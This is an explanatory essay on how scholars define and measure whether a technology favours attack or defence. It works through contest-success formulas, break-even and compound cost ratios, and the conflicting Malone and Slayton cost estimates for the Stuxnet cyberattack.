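# Measuring whether a technology favours attack or defence

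## What it means to say that a technology favours attack or defence

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. The idea comes from the study of war, where writers first applied it only to capturing territory by defeating the army that holds it. Castles favoured the defender in that sense until siege cannon removed much of the advantage, and by the First World War barbed wire and the machine gun had restored it. People now apply the same terms to computer intrusions, engineered pathogens, drones and missiles, and the claim that a new technology "favours offence" matters a good deal in arguments about whether to build it and who should be allowed to use it.

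The claim that a technology favours attack or defence is easier to make than to check. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argued that the balance had stayed roughly stable through several technological revolutions. Fin Moorhouse, now a researcher at Forethought, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that bioweapons surely seem more offence-dominant than fighter planes, since it already takes a lot of money to prevent most of the damage that someone could cause with very little. But he was relying on intuition, and admitted that he could not rigorously say that one technology is more defence-dominant than another because he did not have a good sense of how people make the balance measurable.

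Moorhouse suggested three possible measures. The first is what it costs an attacker to do $1 million of damage "in equilibrium", which roughly means after defenders have adjusted to the threat. The second, from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), is whether successful attacks become more or less feasible when spending on attack and spending on defence both double. The third, which he offered more tentatively, is how much a defender must spend to keep some resource for each dollar the attacker spends, or how much an attacker must spend to seize it for each dollar spent on defence. The first measure gives a sum of money, the second a direction (up or down), and the third a ratio. They would not necessarily rank bioweapons and fighter planes in the same order.

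### Attack on what, by what means, by whom

Nearly all accounts accept the informal definition, as Garfinkel and Dafoe observe, but the accounts differ on what it covers. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest sometimes speaking of "an" offence-defence balance rather than "the" balance, because each balance applies to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. For example, an air force that can easily wreck a bridge may be useless for occupying the province around it. A country that no neighbour could invade may have a power grid that a small team could hack.

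The need to name the actors is less obvious. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) illustrates it with the Napoleonic Wars. In central Europe, Napoleon's armies lived off rich farmland, which let them move fast, encircle their enemies and threaten capitals. Russia was poorer and had thinner farmland, so the invasion of 1812 needed a vast train of supply columns, which slowed the army and made it harder to force the Russians into one decisive battle. Attack was easier between France and Austria than between France and Russia, although the period and the muskets were the same. The English Channel also made Britain harder to attack for centuries.

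Bressler and colleagues count everything that helps or hinders an attacker as part of the offence-defence balance, except the size of the two forces. This includes technology, doctrine, geography, nationalism and even the fear of massacre, which can make defenders fight to the death. In 1940 Germany put nearly all its armour into independent Panzer divisions that could race ahead of the infantry, while France tied more of its tanks to infantry units. Both armies had tanks, but the German way of using them helped an attacker far more. Saying that "tanks favour offence" therefore means that introducing tanks would help attackers more than defenders if everything else stayed the same, but other factors have rarely stayed the same in history.

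The terms "attacker" and "favours" also need defining. Bressler and colleagues define the attacker as the side that strikes first, even if the other side declared war. In 1806, for example, Prussia declared war on France, but Napoleon invaded, so France was the attacker. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, held that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he called a period "offense dominant" when conquest was easier than usual. In this sense, a weapon can favour offence even if attackers who have it still need twice the defender's resources. The same weapon favours defence under a stricter usage, in which offence has the advantage only if a dollar spent on attack beats a dollar spent on defence.

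### Jervis's two questions

Most later work on the subject starts from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Its severity depends partly on the offence-defence balance, a phrase that Jervis noticed people were using for two different things.

A claim that a technology favours attack or defence can be about spending or timing. The spending question is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The timing question is whether, with the forces each side already has, it is better to strike first or to wait and absorb the other side's attack. The answers can differ. For example, bombers parked wing to wing on an open airfield give an enemy a reason to strike first,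 even if a dollar of air defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking aircraft.

The two questions are often linked, however, because the answer to the spending question helps determine how tempting it is to move first. Van Evera gives the example of a surprise strike that reverses the ratio of forces, so that a side outnumbered two to one now outnumbers its enemy two to one. If conquest takes a three-to-one advantage, the strike achieves little, but if it takes only one and a half to one, the strike makes conquest possible.

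Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed a well-known cost ratio for conquest in a 1998 article, where they also argued for treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. Moorhouse's three candidates are also about what money buys. The measures discussed from here on deal with spending and leave out timing.

### Investment, success and damage

"Investment" usually means money, but Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that an analyst can instead count capabilities, such as armoured divisions, or the utility that each side gives up by arming. Dollars are the easiest to count. Nobody has a good way of observing utility, though it is often closer to what drives decisions, since a billion dollars is a far greater sacrifice for a poor state than for a rich one.

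Whether a technology favours attack or defence can also depend on how success is defined. The success of an invasion might be measured by the area captured, the economic value of that area, or a simple yes or no. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI agents against each other in contests where each side attacks the other's servers while trying to keep its own running. Defence is much easier if the defender may simply switch the server off. Once the study counted a defence as successful only if the servers also stayed available, it found no statistically significant difference between the rate of successful defence and the rate at which attackers gained a first foothold. This does not show that the two rates are equal.

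Damage is the loss, in money or lives, that an attack inflicts on the defender or on bystanders. It can be high or low whether or not the attack succeeds. A spy can succeed in copying a file unnoticed and may break nothing, and a botched release of a pathogen could miss its target and still kill thousands. When the outcome is uncertain, the useful measure is expected damage, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million is an expected damage of $1 million.

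### The contest success function

A contest success function ties investment to success. Write A for what the attacker invests, D for what the defender invests and S for the attacker's success, however defined. Then

F(A, D) = E[S],

where E[S] is the success that the attacker can expect on average from that pair of investments. Economists use such functions for contests of many kinds, among them lawsuits and election campaigns. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, compare them to the production functions of ordinary economics, with the difference that the inputs work against one another. (This is Michelle Garfinkel, not Ben.) If success means winning, F is a probability. It lies between 0 and 1, rises when the attacker spends more and falls when the defender does.

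An analyst who knew F for every pair of investments would have little left to argue about on the military side. Any single figure for "the balance" summarises F, and measures give different results because they leave out different parts of it.

The simplest version that still distinguishes attack from defence is the ratio-form contest:

p = θA / (θA + D).

Here p is the attacker's chance of success and θ (theta) is offensive effectiveness, the number of dollars of defence that one dollar of attack offsets. If both sides spend $10 million and θ = 1, the attacker's chance is 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. If θ = 4, it is 40/(40 + 10), or 80%, and the defender would have to spend $40 million to make the odds even. A value below 1 favours defence. At θ = 1/3, for example, an attacker needs three times the defender's spending for an even chance. Bressler and colleagues use the same formula for war between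 two states, with m in place of θ. Garfinkel and Skaperdas express an equivalent version as the favoured side's chance when both hold equal arms, so their 0.8 corresponds to θ = 4.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a review of contest models, describes the formula with θ set to 1 as perhaps the most studied contest success function. It considers this version well suited to cybersecurity, where each extra dollar helps, but less than the last. Hirshleifer noted in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that p can also represent a share of the prize instead of the chance of winning all of it.

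The formula makes the strong assumption that only the ratio of A to D matters, so $1 million against $1 million gives the same odds as $1 billion against $1 billion. This simplifies the algebra but may be false of any given conflict. Hirshleifer compared the formula with one in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' spending. In that version, adding $1 million to each side doesn't change the odds, but doubling both sides' spending helps whichever side was already ahead.

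θ also does not determine by itself how much each side will spend. That depends on the equilibrium, the state in which neither side gains by changing its own spending, given what the other spends. Suppose the target is worth $100 million to both sides and θ = 1. In equilibrium each side spends $25 million. The attacker then has an even chance of winning $100 million, which is worth $50 million, or $25 million after subtracting its spending. If it spent $30 million instead, its chance of success would rise to about 54.5%, but its net gain would fall to $24.5 million. If it spent $20 million, its net gain would fall to $24.4 million. The defender faces the same calculation, so it has no reason to change its spending either. If θ rises to 4, each side spends $16 million in equilibrium and the attack succeeds 80% of the time. Both sides spend less even though offence has become much stronger,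 because an extra dollar now does less to change the result.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models AI in the contest between hackers and defenders, makes the same distinction between a local comparison of effectiveness and the outcome of each side's costs and best responses. Equilibrium analysis also assumes that defenders respond, and some do not. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with organisations that lag in cybersecurity, points out that any attacker has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. In the ratio form, p = 1 when D = 0, however small A is.

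### Arms races and decisions about release

Jervis ties the spending question most directly to arms races. Suppose each side can restore its security by spending 50 cents on new forces for every dollar the other adds. If one state adds $100 million, its rival responds with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and total spending never passes $200 million. If each side must instead spend two dollars to offset one, the same $100 million leads to a response of $200 million, then $400 million, and the race ends only when one side runs out of money or agrees to stop.

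In Bressler and colleagues' model too, a stronger offence raises the arms that states need to keep the peace. But once offence is strong enough to make war unavoidable, strengthening it further reduces what states spend on fighting, because the outcome then depends more on who attacks than on who has the larger army. They find that an intermediate offensive advantage is the worst case and a strong defensive advantage is the best. A measure that shows only which side has the advantage does not distinguish an intermediate advantage from an extreme one.

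Decisions about who gets a technology also depend on whether it is judged to favour attack or defence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose spreading dual-use technology widely where it is defence-dominant and restricting it where it is offence-dominant and potentially catastrophic. This rule depends on classifying the technology correctly, and many tools are hard to classify quickly. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which considers giving defenders earlier or better access to AI, gives the example of a system that automatically probes networks for weaknesses. Defenders can use it to fix those weaknesses, and attackers can use it to exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves policymakers, investors and researchers to weigh whether such defensive work improves security overall or shifts the balance towards attackers. Two officials could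 reach opposite decisions about the same release if one asks what it costs to protect a network against each dollar of attack and the other asks what happens as everyone uses the tool more.

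## The cost of holding or seizing something, per dollar the other side spends

Garfinkel and Dafoe say the most common way to measure the offence-defence balance is to compare what an attacker must invest to reach some level of success with what the defender has invested. The break-even ratio is attacker spending divided by defender spending at the point where the attack just reaches that level. This ratio gives the cost of seizing something for each dollar the other side spends on defence, which is half of Moorhouse's third suggestion.

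In 1995, the international security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones gave the example of a state that must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a defender that invests $1 million, which makes the balance 3:1. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) divides the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This also gives 3:1 here, but the two definitions can differ for larger forces. Lynn-Jones's wording implies that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio depends on the forces the defender actually has, so it could be 3:1 against a small army and something else against a large one. Garfinkel and Dafoe later built this possibility into a general formula.

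The break-even ratio puts the attacker's cost on top, so a larger ratio favours the defender, which is confusing for a measure called the offence-defence balance. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, conceded that "defense-offense balance" would be more precise. Garfinkel and Dafoe invert the fraction so that a higher number means easier attack, and Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one-third. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, keeps the attacker's cost on top and writes the ratio as Y:X, where Y is what the attacker must invest to overcome the defender's X. Figures from different authors can be compared only after checking which cost is on top.

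### How sure the winner wants to be

A ratio of 3:1 means little until someone says how likely the attack is to succeed at that price. Write s for the chance of success the attacker wants. In the ratio-form contest, setting θA/(θA + D) equal to s and rearranging gives

A/D = s / (θ(1 − s)).

For an even chance of success, s/(1 − s) is 1, so the break-even ratio is 1/θ. For a 75% chance it is 3/θ, and for a 90% chance it is 9/θ. A ratio of 3:1 could therefore describe a technology that favours defence (θ = 1/3, with an even chance), neither side (θ = 1, with a 75% chance) or offence (θ = 3, with a 90% chance).

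The other half of Moorhouse's suggestion was the cost of holding something. This is the reciprocal of the cost of seizing it only if both figures assume the same odds that the attacker wins. If seizing a province costs $3 per dollar of defence, for example, holding it at those odds costs 33 cents per dollar of attack. At θ = 1, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of seizing the province must spend $9 for each dollar of defence. The reciprocal is 11 cents of defence per dollar of attack, but a defender who spends that little keeps the province only 10% of the time. For a 90% chance of holding it, the defender must also spend $9 for each dollar of attack.

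| Offensive effectiveness (θ) | Attack dollars per defence dollar, to seize with an even chance | Attack dollars per defence dollar, to seize with a 90% chance | Defence dollars per attack dollar, to hold with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 27 |

The technology in the middle row favours neither side, so attackers and defenders alike must outspend the other side nine to one to be 90% sure of winning. One analyst could report that attackers must outspend defenders nine to one, another could report the reverse, and both would be right. When spending is anywhere between those two extremes, neither side can be 90% sure of winning.

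Lynn-Jones imagined measuring the ratio directly, through a yearly exercise at the US Army's National Training Center in California. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on troops and any existing conventional weapons, at current prices, and could use any tactics. The two forces would fight repeatedly, with the attacking commander getting more and more money, until the attackers won every time, or 70% or 90% of the time. The army could choose any threshold as long as it kept the same one from year to year. Lynn-Jones compared the result to the consumer price index, which tracks a basket of goods that most people do not regularly buy but still gives some idea of the trend.

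Suppose the defenders get $100 million, and the attackers need $450 million to win 90% of the time in the first year but only $300 million five years later. The ratio has fallen from 4.5 to 3, so the exercise has done what Lynn-Jones wanted by showing that attack has become easier. In the ratio-form contest, a ratio of 3 at a 90% threshold means θ = 3, so an attacker with the same budget as the defender would win 75% of the time. Someone who saw only the later ratio might wrongly conclude that defence still had a threefold advantage.

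The army would also need to run the exercise many times. An attacker whose true chance of winning is 80% would win at least 18 of 20 runs about one time in five, and so appear to have reached 90%. At θ = 1, an 80% chance costs $4 per dollar of defence and a 90% chance costs $9, so an unlucky set of runs could put the cost of a 90% chance at $4 instead of $9. A threshold near even odds is easier to locate, because a given percentage change in spending changes the win rate most there.

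### Which war

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio applies to a particular military scenario between a particular pair of states, as Lynn-Jones explains. Each pair therefore has two ratios, one for each possible attacker. France attacking Germany has different ground to cross and a different population to subdue than Germany attacking France.

The ratio also depends on how much territory the attacker wants. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay from The Course Correct illustrates this with two invented countries. Countryland would have to spend three times as much as mountainous Nationplace to capture half its territory. If Countryland wanted all of it, the ratio might fall to 1:1, because Nationplace's small population would be spread too thin to defend everything. The larger conquest could still cost more in total. If Nationplace needed $10 billion to defend half the country and $40 billion to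 defend all of it, Countryland's costs would rise from $30 billion to $40 billion.

The break-even ratio also depends on how much loss the attacker will accept. Suppose a $2 billion force could beat a $1 billion defence but would suffer 50,000 deaths, while a $5 billion force could do it with 5,000. The ratio is 2 for a government that will accept the higher toll and 5 for one that will not. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Lynn-Jones notes that a state that conquers a nuclear-armed one is likely to be destroyed itself, so perhaps no amount of spending would buy a conquest worth having. He left nuclear weapons out of his imagined exercise because they might give the defender an absolute advantage.

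The ratio should also describe whole wars, because an attacker can choose where to fight. The old rule of thumb that attackers need three times the defender's strength to break through applies to the point of attack. Suppose each side has ten divisions and the defender spreads them evenly over ten sectors of the front. The attacker can put three divisions against one sector, outnumbering the defender three to one there, and use the other seven to watch the remaining nine. Whether the attacker then wins the war depends on what the defender can move to the breach in time. A battle ratio of 3:1 is therefore compatible with a war ratio of 1:1, or with a much higher one if the defender keeps strong reserves.

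Finally, Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both sides make the best choices they can about forces and strategy, which separates the balance from military skill. If an army loses because it put its troops in the wrong place, they attribute the loss to poor skill and leave the balance unchanged. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, by contrast, count doctrine as part of the balance. The military scholar Stephen Biddle goes further and argues that how armies use their forces affects the result more than either technology or numbers. If he is right, a ratio that assumes the best choices could be a poor forecast of a war between armies that choose badly. It would still be useful for judging the technology, because generals' mistakes would not change it.

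### Outspending the defender

Predicting who would win a particular war requires knowing how much each side can spend, as well as the break-even ratio. Lynn-Jones describes the balance as the ease with which a state can turn power, meaning resources, into a threat. The attacker's position can be measured by dividing its actual advantage in resources by the advantage it needs. A result above 1 means the attacker has more than enough to reach the chosen level of success, and a result below 1 means it has too little.

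Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's resources for an even chance of winning. The attacker's score, r, is its actual resource ratio divided by this break-even ratio, and in the ratio-form contest its chance of winning is r/(1 + r). An attacker with four times the defender's resources scores 4/3, or 1.33, and has a 57% chance, so exceeding the break-even ratio doesn't guarantee success. An attacker with twice the defender's resources scores 2/3, or 0.67, and has a 40% chance.

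A technology can therefore favour defence and still leave a small state in danger. With the same break-even ratio of 3, an attacker that outspends its victim ten to one has a 77% chance of success. A successful invasion also doesn't prove that offence had the advantage, since the invader may have been much richer.

### When either side could attack

A single ratio is enough when everyone knows which side will attack. Between rival states, either might attack, and each must decide how to divide its spending between forces that can take territory and forces that can hold it. For this case, Glaser and Kaufmann describe a compound balance, which is the product of the break-even ratios for the two directions of attack.

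Suppose two countries, North and South, each want to seize the other's border province. North's province is flat and exposed, so South must spend only 50 cents for each dollar North spends defending it. North must spend $6 for each dollar South spends defending its own province. The compound balance is the product of these ratios, 1/2 × 6 = 3.

This measure compares what each country pays to attack with what it pays to defend, per dollar the other side spends. South pays 50 cents to attack for each dollar North spends on defence, and about 17 cents to defend against each dollar North spends on attack. North pays $6 to attack and $2 to defend. Attack therefore costs each country three times as much as defence. Both get better value from defence, although South's attack on North, taken alone, would suggest that offence has the advantage.

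The compound balance also shows whether both countries can be safe at once. A country is safe here if it could keep the other below the break-even point by putting its whole budget into defence, even if the other put everything into attack. North is safe if it spends at least twice as much as South, and South is safe if North spends no more than six times as much as South, so both are safe when North's budget is between two and six times South's. The compound balance is the top of this range divided by the bottom, which is 3. If each direction of attack had a ratio of 3, the compound balance would be 3 × 3 = 9, and both countries would be safe as long as neither spent more than three times as much as the other.

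When the compound balance is below 1, no spending ratio makes both sides safe. In the Course Correct essay's example, Countryland needs three times Nationplace's spending to attack successfully, but Nationplace needs only one-sixth of Countryland's. The compound balance is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. Countryland is safe only if it spends at least six times as much as Nationplace, and Nationplace is safe only if Countryland spends no more than three times as much. If Countryland spends four times as much, each can conquer the other, and both have reason to worry about who moves first. Countryland's 3:1 attack ratio looks reassuring by itself, so a one-way ratio is not enough to identify this danger.

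The essay concludes that both countries have an incentive to attack, but that which would attack first depends on strategy and context. The claim that both have an incentive may be too strong, because a government also needs a reason to go to war. A low compound balance shows only that offensive forces are better value than defensive ones. Blagden likewise treats the balance as affecting whether states with a motive for aggression act on it.

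The threshold problem is worse for the compound balance, because it multiplies two ratios that each depend on the threshold. With θ = 1 in both directions, the compound balance is 1 if each attacker accepts even odds, but 9 × 9 = 81 if each wants a 90% chance of success. The 81 comes entirely from the higher odds the attackers want, though a reader could mistake it for overwhelming protection. The calculation also needs separate prices for attack and defence, but many forces can do both. A fighter squadron can shoot down bombers over its own cities one week and clear the way for an invasion the next. Blagden notes that some scholars reject any firm line between offence and defence for this reason.

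The essay's larger purpose is to warn against "naive defensive acceleration", its name for the belief that speeding up defensive technologies is the main way to be safe from AI and biotechnology. Its example is contrived, but it shows how a defence against one enemy can make an attack by another more attractive. Countryland builds huge walls, which raise the ratio for Nationplace's attack from 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance between the two countries from 1/2 to 3. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls reduce that danger, so Stateground has more reason to attack Countryland.

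The essay then summarises the whole system in a single number by taking the geometric mean of the pairs' compound balances. It supposes that the balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 1:50, while the balance between Countryland and Nationplace is 3:1. The square root of 0.02 × 3 is about 0.24, or roughly 1:4, which suggests that offence dominates the system. The essay leaves open whether averaging is the right approach. There is good reason to think it is not, because adding three more pairs of countries with a compound balance of 3:1 each would raise the average to about 1.1, slightly in favour of defence, without making Stateground's pathogens any less dangerous. For catastrophic weapons, the balance of the worst pair is more useful to a government than the average.

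The compound balance is also of little use for analysing terrorism. According to the essay, it makes sense in a case like lone-wolf bioterrorism to treat one side as always the defender, which leaves only the one-way ratio. That ratio is hard to apply to bioweapons too, because the attacker does not seize anything. An analyst could define success as an outbreak that kills 10,000 people and find, say, that an attacker needs $10 million to overcome $10 billion of vaccines, disease surveillance and hospital capacity, a ratio of 1:1,000. But the same $10 billion also protects against natural epidemics and every other would-be attacker, so dividing it by one attacker's budget makes defence look like worse value than it is. The ratio makes much more sense for fighter planes in a war between two air forces, because each side buys its aircraft largely to fight the other.

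### Levy's complaint

The political scientist Jack Levy argued in 1984 that the offence-defence balance was too vague to be useful in theoretical work. Writers were using the phrase to mean the ease of conquering territory, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defence, the incentive to strike first and several other things, and then drawing conclusions as if these were all one quantity.

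Levy had a point, because the definitions can disagree about the same war. Suppose an attacker spends $3 billion against a $1 billion defence, which gives it an even chance of success. It wins, losing 2,000 soldiers to the defender's 4,000, and captures 500 square kilometres. The break-even ratio is 3:1, which favours defence. Van Evera suggested asking how likely a determined aggressor would be to conquer a state with comparable resources. If the ratio-form contest holds, that probability is 25%, which also favours defence. Biddle has used attackers lost per defender lost, which is one-half here and seems to favour offence. He has also used attackers lost per unit of territory, which is four per square kilometre here and favours neither side unless it is compared with another war.

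Glaser and Kaufmann respond to the charge of vagueness by choosing one definition and stating it exactly. In 2001, Lynn-Jones instead thought that scholars should stop looking for a single definition, since the rival definitions belong to separate theories that explain different things. Explaining why whole eras were warlike requires a measure of technology that applies to every state, while studying a particular arms race requires a measure for the two states involved. The two answers are compatible, because a researcher can use Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio for a question about the cost of conquest without claiming that everyone else defines the offence-defence balance the same way.

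Scholars find it harder to agree on what should count as a cause of the balance. Blagden reports that some favour a "core" version of the theory, which includes only technology, for three reasons. The first is that technology appears in every version of the theory. The second is that it is the only cause that operates across the whole international system, since geography differs from place to place. The third is that a theorist with a long list of causes can explain any war after the fact by picking whichever cause fits. Defenders of a "broad" version reply that geography, politics and other factors also help one side more than the other, so leaving them out gives the wrong answer about real wars.

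Van Evera's list of factors is among the broadest, covering technology, doctrine, troop placement, geography, how popular governments are, alliances and the behaviour of neutral states. He combines them using his own estimates. Richard Betts called the result a "bloated concept" that mixed the balance with relative power. Lynn-Jones points out that before the Second World War, Germany overrated the diplomatic power of offence while other states overrated the military power of defence. Van Evera let these errors cancel out and recorded beliefs about the balance as close to reality, although nearly everyone was wrong. He has challenged critics to find mistakes in his historical coding, but it is hard to see how they could settle the matter when the weights are matters of judgement.

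Glaser and Kaufmann take a middle position. They count technology, geography, nationalism and whether conquered resources can help pay for the conquest, but leave out total power, skill, alliances and the advantage of moving first. If an invasion force costs $3 billion but captured factories and oil bring in $1 billion during the conquest, the attacker's net cost is $2 billion.

The dispute over causes matters less when measuring a cost ratio, because the cost of a successful invasion already reflects mountains, hostile villagers and good anti-tank weapons, whether or not a theorist counts them as causes. The dispute becomes important when explaining why the ratio changed. To isolate the effect of tanks, an analyst must estimate the ratio for the same two countries with and without them, which is harder than measuring it once.

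### Can anyone measure it?

Blagden reports a further criticism, that the ratio is plausible in theory but impossible to measure. Because wars are uncertain, nobody can know the smallest force that would have won. Critics therefore prefer measures they can count, such as casualties or territory captured.

An analyst can account for the uncertainty of war by choosing a threshold, such as a 70% chance of success, and asking how much it costs to reach it, as Lynn-Jones proposed for his training exercise. This answers Garfinkel and Dafoe's objection that Lynn-Jones's 1995 definition and Glaser and Kaufmann's both treat victory as something that a certain level of spending guarantees. The threshold can also be set for partial success, such as shutting down half of a country's power stations for a week.

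Estimating the cost ratio is the main difficulty, though Glaser and Kaufmann argue that critics exaggerate how hard it is. The method they propose resembles work that military analysts already do. An analyst starts with the defender's forces and estimates what an attacker would have to buy to beat them, given the terrain and the weapons available. Lynn-Jones calls this complex but manageable, and notes that John Mearsheimer, a leading critic of offence-defence theory, used much the same information to judge whether a rapid armoured invasion could succeed. Such estimates can be wrong, but governments have to make them when they decide how large an army to maintain.

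Past wars give only limited evidence of the spending ratio at which attacker and defender have even odds. A single war produces one result at one ratio. If an attacker wins with twice the defender's resources, the even-odds ratio might be below 2, or it might be 4 and the attacker was lucky. Many wars would narrow this down if they were a fair sample, but they are not. As Blagden observes, wars happen only when at least one side thinks conditions are good enough to gamble on violence. If states attack only when they expect a 70% chance of winning, attackers will win often even in periods when defence is so strong that states rarely attack.

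## Whose costs count: opposite verdicts on the Stuxnet cyberattack

Two researchers who priced the Stuxnet cyberattack reached opposite verdicts, even though cyberattacks might seem easier to price than wars because computers, software and programmers' time are all for sale. Stuxnet, which security researchers found in 2010, was a computer worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread through flaws in Microsoft Windows until it reached the Siemens equipment that controlled the plant's centrifuges, and then made the centrifuges fail.

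*Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012) estimated that the defenders against Stuxnet spent about $7 for every dollar the attackers spent. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) concluded that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. Malone and Slayton disagreed mainly about what the attack involved.

### Malone's price list

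Patrick Malone, then a US Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School, thought the offence-defence balance would be easier to measure in cyberspace because it is usually clear whether a program is for attack or defence. He added up each side's wages, hardware and software. He left out training because he assumed attackers and defenders need about the same amount. He counted only equipment bought specifically for attack or defence, such as a company's firewall but not its printers. Most of his prices came from online listings in November 2012, and his salary figures from an American recruitment firm's guide.

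| | Cheap attacker | Cheap defender | Expensive attacker | Expensive defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $26,687 | $29,807 | $508,714 | $989,939 |
| Hardware | $280 | $5,678 | $10,239 | $191,045 |
| Software | $103 | $140 | $55 | $177,942 |
| Total | $27,070 | $35,625 | $519,008 | $1,358,926 |

The cheap defender spends $1.32 for each dollar the cheap attacker spends, and the expensive defender spends $2.62 for each dollar the expensive attacker spends. These are not break-even ratios, because the calculation does not show whether a $27,070 attack would get through a $35,625 defence.

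The figure of $1.32 also depends heavily on Malone's assumption that the cheap attacker uses a quarter of a security specialist's year, while the cheap defender uses a third of a network specialist's. If the attacker also needed a third of a year, the attack would cost $35,966, slightly more than the defence. Malone left out the price of zero-days, which are software flaws known to the attacker but not the defender, because few attackers use them. He cites prices from $5,000 to $250,000, and adding even a $10,000 zero-day would make the attack cost more than the defence.

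His best-known figure, $131 of defence per dollar of attack, compares all attackers with all US companies. The security firm Symantec had counted an average of 82 targeted attacks on companies per day in 2011. Malone multiplied this by 5.7 million companies to get 470 million attacks a day. He then timed how long it takes to scan a network address for openings, and calculated that about 85,600 attackers could do that much scanning, or one for every 67 companies. Multiplying 67 by the ratios for the cheap and expensive pairs gives $88 and $175, which he averaged to get $131.

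The multiplication by 5.7 million looks like a mistake, because Symantec's figure seems to be the total for all companies. He also treats scanning an address as an attack, so by his method a single attacker could carry out 82 attacks in about 11 minutes. Even with better data, the result would depend mostly on the number of attackers. If that number doubled, the ratio would halve and defence would look like better value, although every company would be in more danger.

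### A year's security budget against one attack

Malone found the most lopsided ratio in Estonia. In 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, and attackers responded by flooding government, bank and news websites with traffic for about four weeks. He estimated that they spent $72,000 renting botnets (networks of hijacked computers). He counted the cost of defence as the annual computer security spending of the whole government, two banks and three news organisations. He inferred this spending largely from American and industry averages, and it came to $30.5 million, or $424 for each dollar spent on the attack.

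Counting only the four weeks of the attack would reduce the defenders' cost to $2.3 million and the ratio to about $33. Even that is too high, because the same staff and software also protected Estonia against fraud, viruses and other potential attackers.

The ratio of $424 also does not measure the cost of offsetting an extra dollar of attack, which is what Jervis asked about. Martin Libicki, a specialist in cyberwar, judged in 2009 that this takes far more than an extra dollar of defence, according to Huntley and Shives's *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*. He may have been right, but Estonia's total spending is poor evidence for it, because Estonia would not have needed another $30.5 million of computer security if the attackers had spent another $72,000.

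Malone's estimate for Stuxnet has the same problem. He assumed that ten people worked on the attack for four years, which cost $3.5 million in wages. He added $242,000 for computing, $20,000 for a centrifuge to test the worm on, and 25% for secrecy, for a total of $4.7 million. For the defence, he averaged three rough estimates of Iran's annual nuclear budget, which ranged from $224 million to $826 million. He assumed that Iran spent the same share of this budget on security as the US National Nuclear Security Administration does. That put the cost of defence at $34.3 million, or $7.30 for each dollar spent on the attack.

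The $34.3 million includes physical security, which he counted because it also mattered in this attack. But the American agency spent only about 0.26% of its budget on information security. If Iran spent the same share, its computer defences cost $1.1 million a year, and the attack cost about four times as much. He also compared four years of attack with only one year of defence. The table shows the dollars of defence per dollar of attack for each combination.

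| Defence spending counted | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear security | $7.30 | $29 |
| Information security only | $0.24 | $0.96 |

His data therefore support anything from a 29-fold cost advantage for the attackers to a fourfold one for the defenders. He admitted the data were very rough, but still thought they clearly showed that the balance favoured attack.

### Why Slayton got the opposite answer

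Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, estimates in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Stuxnet and the defenders only tens of millions.

The main expense was intelligence, as she explains in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), a policy brief based on her article. To damage the centrifuges covertly, the attackers had to know how Natanz ran them, including the methods and settings for controlling their pressure. Engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down or storing it on a computer, so hackers cannot simply steal it. A government also needs spies on the ground, who are expensive and take serious risks.

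| | Malone | Slayton |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence about the plant | No separate cost | The great expense |
| Other skilled labour for the attack | Ten computer specialists for four years, $3.5 million | Hackers who find and exploit zero-days, and nuclear engineers |
| Attackers' equipment | Computing and one centrifuge, $0.26 million | A smaller cost than skilled labour |
| Total cost of attack | $4.7 million, including 25% for secrecy | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
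| Total cost of defence | $34.3 million | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Value of the goal | Left out | About $10 billion a year |

The two totals for defence are about the same size, so the verdicts differ because of the estimates of the attack's cost. With computing and secrecy included, each person on Malone's team costs about $117,000 a year. At that rate, the attack would cost more than the $34.3 million defence if it took 73 people instead of ten. Ten was the top of Symantec's estimate for the core programming team, which excluded managers, quality testers and the people who set up test systems. Spies and nuclear engineers would add to that number. An operation of well over 73 people seems plausible for two governments attacking a guarded nuclear plant, so Slayton is more likely to be right about which side spent more.

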